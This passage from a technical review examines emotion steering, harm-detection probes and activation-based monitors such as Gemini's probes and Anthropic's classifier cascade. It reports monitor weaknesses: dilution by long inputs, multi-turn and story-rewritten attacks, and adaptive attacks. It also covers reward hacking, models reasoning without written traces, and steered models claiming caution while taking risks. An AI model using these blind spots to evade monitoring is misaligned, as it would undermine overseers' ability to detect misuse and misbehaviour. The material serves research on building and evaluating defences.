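This weakens the explanation that the model became afraid and therefore careful. The fear direction can control the rating, but it may play no part in the decision when nobody injects it. Subtracting fear eliminated Red ratings, but this doesn't settle the question, because the steering also disrupted discrimination and there were only ten Red ratings to begin with.

The effect might also come from unpleasantness in general rather than fear. Zhou had planned to compare fear with sadness, but the sadness direction was unusable at every strength. At the strength used in the main experiment, Zhou compared fear with only one random direction. At twice that strength, five other random directions raised detection by at most 10.8 percentage points, compared with 62.2 for fear, so a chance effect seems unlikely. The experiment covers only one model and 65 buildings.

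### Fear and risky choices

Fear also makes people avoid gambles, and something similar happens in Qwen3-4B. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, had this small reasoning model choose between a sure sum S and a chance p of winning a larger sum G. They described its choices with

P(gamble) = σ(τ(pG − S) + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term τ measures how strongly the choice depends on the difference in expected value, and b is a general preference for or against gambling. Their roles resemble those of discrimination and criterion.

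A model that follows expected value should choose a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5, because the gamble is worth $10 on average. Without any induced emotion, Qwen3 followed this rule closely. When a prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Steering with a fear vector had a milder effect. The model gambled less but still took better gambles more often than worse ones.

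The researchers also fitted a curve in which a sum x has a subjective value of x^ρ. With ρ = 1 the value equals the sum, and both kinds of fear lowered ρ below 1, which discourages gambling. With ρ = 0.5, for example, the sure $5 is worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble is worth 0.1 × √100 = 1, so the model should take the $5. Tak and colleagues found the effects of steering more human-like than those of prompting, but smaller and less reliable.

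The effects of fear prompts and fear vectors can differ in more than strength. The steered model's choices still depended on the risk, whereas those of a model that refuses every gamble no longer do.

### Describing oneself as cautious

A model that describes itself as more cautious doesn't necessarily behave more cautiously. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models' stated willingness to take risks with their behaviour. The models filled in two questionnaires and played two games. In one game the player turns over cards for points until a losing card appears, and in the other the player inflates a balloon that may burst.

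The researchers built steering directions in nine ways, added each at the same strength in the questionnaires and the games, and compared the effects with those of random directions. The table counts the combinations of method, model and test in which a direction clearly beat the random ones.

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices in the games | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or personality types | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
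| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Directions made from instructions seem to control both, but much of their effect on the games came from cues such as large numbers. For example, an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible expresses a preference for large quantities as well as for risk. Removing twelve directions for such cues left only 32% of the effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for directions made from the model's own choices. But the own-choice directions kept only 7% of their effect when used in the other game.

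The directions that changed self-description were nearly perpendicular to those that changed behaviour, so the researchers could combine one of each kind with opposite signs. In 69% to 89% of these combinations, depending on the model, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions, which means a steered model can describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

This resembles the finding by Chen and colleagues that the direction behind a BLOCK verdict hardly affected which tool a model chose. It also limits what we can conclude about caution from the building experiment. A Red rating is a stated judgment, and Zhou didn't test whether fear would change what a model does about a dangerous building, such as whether an agent would cancel a visit. In the games, the researchers measured single choices from the probabilities of possible answers, so they didn't test how a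 longer task would unfold.

### Threat and hostility

Fear can lead to aggression as well as caution. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, studied this in a simulated town of 25 agents, all run by the open model Mistral Small 24B. They divided the agents into two arbitrary groups and independently varied realistic threat (to physical safety and resources) and symbolic threat (to values and traditions). To do this, they repeatedly inserted statements into each agent's perceptions and memory that it did or didn't feel threatened in each way by the other group. They ran each of the four combinations ten times, for three simulated days.

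To check for internal signals of realistic and symbolic threats, researchers computed a vector for each kind by subtracting the mean activations on 120 matched descriptions without a threat from those on 120 short descriptions with one. On new descriptions, the realistic-threat vector separated the two groups by 2.90 standard deviations and the symbolic-threat vector by 1.25. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.98 and 0.81. The two kinds of threat were also easy to tell apart.

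The researchers then steered the model in 20 encounters with members of the other group and had GPT-4o rate its hostility from 1 to 5. A vector made from the model's own hostile and non-hostile behaviour raised the average rating from 1.63 to 4.44. Vectors made from the threat statements raised it much less, by about 0.55 standard deviations for realistic threat and 0.78 for symbolic threat. The researchers compared these results with the unsteered model rather than with random vectors, so some of the smaller effects may come from disturbing the model.

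In the town, realistic threat increased hostility more than symbolic threat did. The coefficients in the statistical model imply that realistic threat alone raised the rate of hostile actions by about 39%, and symbolic threat alone by about 17%. The two together raised it by about 40%, so symbolic threat added almost nothing when a realistic threat was present. Friendly or neutral contact between the groups predicted less hostility in the following hour.

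Abdurahman and colleagues describe a chain in which threat statements activate threat signals, which activate hostility and produce hostile acts. But symbolic threat statements activated the hostility vector more than realistic ones did, and steering with the symbolic threat vector increased hostility more than steering with the realistic one, yet realistic threat caused more hostile acts in the town. The researchers manipulated threat in the town through text, without steering, so the agents may have responded to the statements partly through something other than this chain.

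In preliminary tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 refused to produce any hostility between the groups, and the researchers picked Mistral because its safety training was weaker. A threat signal that leads to aggression in Mistral might lead to refusal in a model with stronger safety training.

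## Whether probes detect harm or the wording of harmful prompts

Much of the evidence that models recognise danger comes from probes with very high scores, but some of those scores were easy to get. In Maruyama and Pace's tests, directions from a nearly untrained model separated harmful from harmless prompts. In the clinical study, a probe at Qwen's earliest layer did almost as well as the best one. Vocabulary alone was probably enough to produce both results. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that harm probes in general mostly learn how harmful prompts are worded.

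### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each probe used the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token and was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same two datasets.

The researchers then trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. These probes flagged only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections they hadn't been trained on, and 5% to 21% of the harmless instructions in the Dolly dataset. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. A threshold set too high would explain the missed harmful prompts, but not why harmless prompts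 passed it more often in those nine cases.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words. On familiar data it scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. A probe could therefore get a high score on these datasets by detecting only words and short sequences of words, although this result doesn't show that the probes rely on them.

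### Harmless content in the same sentence

To test what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new versions as harmless. The probes had scored about 99% on the original data, but they classified only 8% to 37% of the new prompts correctly. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

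The table restates these results as the share of prompts that the probes flagged as harmful.

| Content | Original sentence structure | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | About 99% | Not tested |
| Harmless | 63–92% | 0–17% |

Sentence structure clearly has a large effect on the probes, but the result for rephrased harmful prompts is missing. If the probes also stopped flagging those prompts, they would be responding to little besides phrasing. If they still flagged them, they would be detecting harm too, with phrasing as an extra cue. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest something in between, because a linear probe still did fairly well on their reworded prompts, some of which were harmful, but so did a text classifier.

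The replaced words had some effect too. If a probe flags 99% of the harmful originals and 80% of the harmless versions, roughly as Llama's did, d′ is 2.33 − 0.84 = 1.49. Some of the harmless versions may also have kept part of the original meaning, because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A model that treats "lauder" as a misspelling might still represent something close to money laundering.

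Alarming vocabulary fooled the probes as well. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

### Questions, commands and full stops

These results show that the probes in the study don't detect harm reliably, but are weaker evidence about probes trained on better data. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca contains mostly commands, so a probe can separate the two by treating questions as harmful. It would then miss the harmful commands in AdvBench and HarmBench and flag the harmless questions in Dolly, which fits the results. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

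Llorente-Saguer used only commands, taking the harmful ones from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The resulting directions separated two harmful datasets not used to derive them, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, from harmless prompts, including alarming-sounding ones from XSTest, with average AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98. These scores may overstate how well the directions detect harm, because the XSTest prompts are mostly questions and the harmful prompts were mostly commands. On harder material, Klerings and colleagues' probe, which was also trained only on commands, was right only about 70% of the time.

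Even two sets of commands can differ in trivial ways. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation. If Wang and colleagues kept it, their AdvBench probes may have learned to detect the full stop, which the harmless versions would also have had. Punctuation can't explain the whole result, because probes trained on HarmBench prompts, which had no final punctuation, failed in the same way.

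Using the last layer doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval caught 23% to 33% of AdvBench at the first layer, 32% to 46% at a middle layer, and 34% to 43% at the last layer. Base models and other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

A failed probe doesn't show that the model lacks a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models classified 96% to 100% of them correctly. But this comparison favours the models because it used only the original prompts, in which alarming words often reveal the answer. The "make a bread" versions would have been a better test.

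The researchers also plotted the activations along their main axes of variation, and the harmless versions lay close to the harmful originals. Such a plot can easily miss a harm signal. In Llorente-Saguer's models, the harm direction was about 82 degrees from the main axis of variation among harmless prompts, so it would barely show up along that axis.

### Leaving out whole datasets

More varied training data helps but doesn't solve the problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in an email or document to hijack an agent). For each dataset, Fomin trained a new probe on the other 17 and tested it on the one left out.

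The table compares these probes with those of Wang and colleagues on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each figure is the share of unfamiliar prompts that the probes flagged.

| Training data | AdvBench (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| All of Fomin's datasets except the one tested | 90.8% | 42.8% | 0.4% |

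With varied training data, the probe detects most AdvBench prompts and almost never flags Dolly prompts, but it still misses more than half of the HarmBench prompts. Across all the datasets, the probe's AUROC on Llama was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same sources and 0.912 when Fomin tested it on whole datasets left out of training. In three other models from the Gemma and Qwen families, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

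Some of this drop may come from how it was measured. Fomin pooled the scores of separately trained probes to compute one AUROC, and a score of 2 from one probe may not mean the same as a score of 2 from another. A new dataset can also contain an unfamiliar kind of attack, and the probe would then do badly even if it ignored wording.

Fomin suspected that the probes were recognising datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could label any prompt from these eleven by identifying its source. A classifier trained on raw activations identified the correct dataset 89% of the time, and one trained on SAE features did so 97% of the time.

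To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared the weight w that a probe gives to an SAE feature with the weight it gives when dataset i is missing:

retention = smallest value, over all datasets, of w(without i) / w

A feature with a weight of 0.80 that falls to 0.20 without one dataset has a retention of 0.25. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5. But removing those 14 lowered the AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by only 0.1 point, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the drop.

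Removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets worsened detection slightly, by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. Fomin infers that the signals for dataset and harm overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable with this data because some datasets are entirely malicious and others entirely harmless, so harm itself helps distinguish them. The result therefore doesn't show how much of a probe's score comes from irrelevant features of the datasets.

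### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Wang and colleagues found that models classify harm well when asked, so asking a model about harm might also help a probe detect it. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) recommends prompted probing, which means describing the monitoring task to the model before reading its activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) examines which part of such a description matters.

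The researchers added a short text after the user's message and trained the probe on the last token of that text. They discarded the text before the model replied, so the reply stayed the same. They used 13 datasets and again tested each probe on a dataset that was not used to train it. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, over the nine datasets with malicious prompts.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
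|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| An instruction to classify its grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| An instruction to classify its length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| An instruction to classify it as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

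In Llama and Gemma, the labels A and B, which have no stated meaning, worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". The real labels had a clearer advantage when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms. In Llama, they raised the share of malicious prompts caught by 20 percentage points, while A and B lowered it by 8. In Gemma, the real labels raised it by 24 points and A and B raised it by 18. In Qwen, the two sets of labels did about equally well.

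David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify improves the ranking, whatever the labels mean. The evidence is mixed. Asking Llama to classify by length made its probe worse. The instruction to read carefully also looks useless in Llama mainly because of one dataset, where the AUROC fell from 83 to 63. On the other eight datasets, that instruction raised the AUROC by an average of 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 for the request to classify as malicious or benign.

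For probes that combine activations from all the tokens, most of the benefit came from adding any text at all. At the main layer tested in each model, adding the fact about the ocean raised the AUROC, averaged over four such probes, by 1.5 points in Llama and 2.0 in Gemma. Adding the malicious-or-benign instruction raised it by 1.9 and 2.7 points.

Better detection on unfamiliar datasets is useful whatever the cause, but it doesn't prove that the probe detects harm. The added text is the same for every prompt, so it can't separate malicious from harmless prompts by itself, but it changes what the model computes about the prompt at the token where the probe reads. In Gemma, the directions for different malicious datasets were nearly perpendicular without any added text, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. With an added instruction to classify, the similarity rose to 0.90. A single direction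 could then detect malicious prompts from all the datasets, but it might still be detecting alarming vocabulary or a commanding tone that they share.

David and Fomin argue that trigger words cannot explain the gain, because the A and B labels contain no vocabulary about attacks. This rules out only trigger words in the added text. The user's message still contains trigger words, and the instruction may make the model represent them more clearly. None of the 13 datasets consists of alarming but harmless prompts, which could have tested this. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harm. They suggest trying the same instruction with a probe for something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task. An equal gain would mean that the instruction makes activations easier to read in general.

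### Alarming words in both groups

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes on prompts whose alarming words don't show whether they are harmful. The full version of XSTest contrasts harmless prompts with harmful ones that use the same words. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with a question about killing a person. Tsatsos left out one group of harmless prompts at a time, together with its harmful counterparts, and trained on the rest, so the probe was also tested on kinds of alarming wording it had not seen in training.

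On four base models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had 0.73. This is the clearest evidence here that a harm probe can detect more than vocabulary, but it doesn't settle what else the probe detects. The model learned in pretraining that words like "person" and "neighbour" are related, which a classifier can't learn by counting characters in a few hundred prompts. A text classifier with similar information about word meanings would be a stronger baseline.

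The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a different collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.67 (Llama) to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They seem to respond partly to harm and partly to wording that sounds harmful.

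Tsatsos also found that thresholds don't carry over between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. A probe can therefore score much worse on new data at a fixed threshold even when it still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well, which may explain some of the low scores Wang and colleagues reported.

Training probes on more harmless text about sensitive subjects doesn't necessarily stop the false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes still flagged harmless scientific text because of a few sensitive terms, and that requiring evidence from several passages helped.

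### Controls for a probe study

A convincing claim that a probe detects harm needs four controls, and none of these studies has all of them.

| Study | Matched wording | Whole datasets left out | Alarming but harmless prompts | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llorente-Saguer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fomin | No | Yes | No dedicated set | No |
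| David and Fomin | No | Yes | No dedicated set | No |
| Tsatsos | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Researchers should pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that differs only in the fact that creates the danger, as in the paracetamol test, which changes only the dose. They should then rephrase both prompts to measure the effects of content and phrasing separately. They should also test a text classifier on the same prompts, ideally one with some knowledge of word meanings.

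Testing the probe on whole datasets left out of training shows whether it has learned patterns specific to its training datasets. The harmful and harmless training prompts should also have the same form. For example, both could be commands. Reporting results at a threshold fixed in advance, as well as the AUROC, also helps.

A probe that detects only alarming words would rarely flag ordinary chat, so a test that uses ordinary chat as its only harmless comparison can't show whether a probe detects harm or wording. Evaluations should also include harmless prompts with alarming wording and report the false-alarm rate on them separately, because an average over many easier prompts can hide a high rate.

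A probe could pass all these tests by reading information that the model never uses, as Llorente-Saguer acknowledges about the directions in that study. To rule this out, researchers need to steer the model along the probe's direction or ablate that direction, ideally measuring the effect with the reply inversion test rather than by counting refusals. A developer who only wants a monitor doesn't need this causal test, because a probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the same information.

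## Activation probes as monitors in deployed systems

A probe becomes a monitor when a developer runs it on live conversations and uses its score to trigger an action, such as a refusal or a closer check. Most of the probes in the last section scored short, separate prompts, but a deployed monitor has to score conversations that are thousands of tokens long and nearly all harmless. It also has to use little enough compute to run on every conversation.

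### From token scores to an alarm

The developer first chooses which tokens the probe reads. Latent Guard reads only the last token of the instruction, but monitors built by large developers score every token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Google's Gemini models that read only the user's input, so they can act before the model replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Anthropic's Claude that also reads the reply. This probe can catch harm that becomes clear only in the reply, but it has to score the text while the model is still writing it.

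The developer then needs a rule for combining, or pooling, the token scores. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens, including a harmful request of 20 tokens. The harmful tokens score 5, all others score −1, and the alarm goes off if the combined score is above 0. A second conversation of the same length is harmless, but one stray token in it scores 5.

| Pooling rule | Conversation with the harmful request | Harmless conversation with a stray token |
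|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −0.88 (missed) | −0.99 (no alarm) |
| Highest single token | 5 (caught) | 5 (false alarm) |
| Highest average of 10 consecutive tokens | 5 (caught) | −0.4 (no alarm) |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It computes

score = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) and sⱼ = v · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j, and training sets the vectors q and v. The first vector picks out the tokens that matter, and the second scores them.

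Developers usually set a monitor's threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can accept, then measure how much harm the probe catches at that rate. David and Fomin describe a false-alarm rate of 1% as the strict setting at which deployed guardrails run. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Only whoever runs the model can reuse its activations this way. A new model also needs a new probe, or at least a check that the old one still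 works.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used activation probes to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences. These include hazards, such as a patient asking about a symptom, as well as harmful requests, such as a user planning a crime. The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

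The researchers used GPT-4o to write the training examples. The first examples relied too much on particular words, so the researchers changed the procedure and removed examples dominated by such words. They then tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical records and conversations about mental health. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they used roughly a millionth of the compute.

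Attention pooling worked best on the development data, but only slightly better than a plain average. Reading only the last token consistently worked poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, which would explain why averaging did well here, even though it would miss the short harmful request in the table.

The probe still misclassified some messages because of particular words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but as low-stakes once the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also fail to flag praise for "responsible money laundering". Training on as few as 32 labelled examples of the kind of data it would monitor improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probe may partly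 have learned to match GPT-4o's labelling of high stakes, although human labels mostly agreed with GPT-4o's.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how rare harm is. Suppose a service handles a million messages and 0.1% of them are harmful. With the probe's 43% detection rate and 1% false alarms,

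harmful messages caught = 0.43 × 1,000 = 430

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

share of alarms that are real = 430 / (430 + 9,990) ≈ 4%

Half the cases in McKenzie and colleagues' test data were high-stakes. At that proportion, the same two rates would make about 98% of alarms correct. A monitor can therefore do very well on a balanced test and still overwhelm its operators with false alarms in deployment if high-stakes cases are rare there.

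Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real much more than catching more harmful messages would. If the probe caught every harmful message, only 9% of its alarms would be real. If it still caught 43% of harmful messages but raised false alarms at a tenth of the current rate, 30% of its alarms would be real.

A slower, more accurate second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the harmful messages it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. Of the 10,420 alarms, it would confirm 387 harmful messages and about 100 harmless ones, so 79% of the confirmed alarms would be real. The 1% figure is optimistic, because harmless messages that fool the probe may also be hard for the second model. If it wrongly confirmed 10% of them, 28% of the confirmed alarms would be real.

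The second check can't recover the 570 harmful messages that the probe missed. But the developer can lower the probe's threshold, since its alarms no longer reach users directly. If the probe then catches 80% of the harmful messages and flags 5.5% of the harmless ones, the second model reads about 56,000 messages instead of a million. If the second model still confirms 90% of the harmful messages it reads and 1% of the harmless ones, it confirms 720 harmful messages and about 550 harmless ones. The lower threshold catches more harmful messages than before, but it also produces more false alarms and requires more computing.

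McKenzie and colleagues tested a two-stage system of this kind. They sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, sending 40% of the cases worked as well as running that model on all of them. Looking for doubtful cases near the median makes sense only because half of the test cases were high-stakes. In traffic with 0.1% harmful messages, the median message is plainly harmless, so this rule would mostly send the second model cases that are not in doubt.

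### Very long inputs to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, but they trained most of the probes on short ones because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on short harmful requests accompanied by large amounts of ordinary code.

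| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
| Highest-token probe (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% |
| Attention probe with a 10-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% |
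| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% |

Averaging fails because the harmless text outweighs the request. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, can still fail this way on longer inputs. In the earlier example, suppose the probe gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. Among 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones get 67% of the total weight and the pooled score is 3.0. Among 900,000 tokens, they get 0.2% and the score falls to −0.99.

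The remedy is to apply the attention weights only within a ten-token window, slide the window along the prompt and keep the highest result. Adding more text then can't dilute a harmful passage, but it does give the probe more chances to flag harmless code by mistake. Using the single highest-scoring token instead of a window makes these false alarms much more common, and one version of that probe flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

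Even with the window, the selected probe missed 26% of the attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. When asked to classify the same prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%. Inputs optimised against a probe can defeat it, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

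The researchers set each threshold to minimise a weighted average of the error rates. The stated weights are 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity. The published weighted test error is 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash, but these figures can be reproduced only if a missed attack has a weight of 2. With the stated weight of 5, the errors would be about 4.2% for the probe and 3.1% for Flash. According to the paper's text, one of the probes outperforms all the language models, but in its results Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have lower errors than every probe.

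The best results came from using a probe and a language model together. The probe decided the clear cases and passed any that scored between two thresholds to the language model. One combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Google has since put misuse probes based on this work into the versions of Gemini that the public uses.

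### Probes in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's first system used only separate models, called constitutional classifiers. They were trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

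In the newer system, a linear probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For instance, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. The probe's score therefore still affects the final decision after the probe triggers the classifier.

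Training a probe to judge unfinished text raises a difficulty. The labels describe whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that beginning a low score. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single stray token matters less, and then weight the error at each position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

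where zₜ is the averaged score and τ is 1. A position with a score of 2 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can then call the beginning harmless at almost no cost, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the penalty on the highest scores, which are the ones that would cause a false alarm.

On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain weapons information, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The probe's scores also agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which suggests activations provide some information that a classifier reading the text tends to miss.

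Anthropic ran the system for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which scores real conversations without affecting them. The probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Fewer than 1% of the probe's alarms therefore ended in a refusal flag, and nobody knows how many of those flags were justified.

The table compares the successive systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

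| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

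The reduction in computation is large, and the final eightfold reduction came mainly from using a probe as the first stage. The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the previous system's vulnerability rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is little evidence of improvement. The new system's refusal rate also isn't the lowest in the table. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

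### Asking the model, or reading its activations

Anthropic also uses self-assessment, a monitor that relies on Claude's own ratings instead of a probe. As *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes, the system adds a short instruction after each reply for Claude to rate the safety of the conversation. The conversation is still in memory, so the rating requires only a few extra tokens.

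At a 1% false-alarm rate, self-assessment with Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones. The comparison doesn't count harm that both missed. Under the assumptions of the base-rate example, about 7% of the alarms would be real at a 78% detection rate, so this monitor also needs a second check. Anthropic has used it since June 2026 as one layer among several, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

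Self-assessment depends on the model writing down what it has recognised. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that a model's written text may become a worse guide to its behaviour as it does more of its thinking without writing it out. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that developers need to improve and deploy monitors that read activations. Lindsey's main concern is misbehaviour by the model itself, and the production results on users' requests provide little evidence about how well monitors detect that.

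Probes already exist for reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by cheating, for example by copying an answer key. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that probes caught cases missed by language models reading the written reasoning. Goodfire computed the underlying direction as a difference in mean activations, using simple synthetic code examples. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, and false alarms matter much less when the behaviour is that common.

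### Single neurons as untrained detectors

All of these probes need labelled examples, which a developer may not have for a new kind of harm. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tries using the model's own neurons instead. An active neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, without any training, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and what they contribute to the output.

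In open-weight models, the neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer could therefore use a neuron until they have collected enough examples to train a probe.

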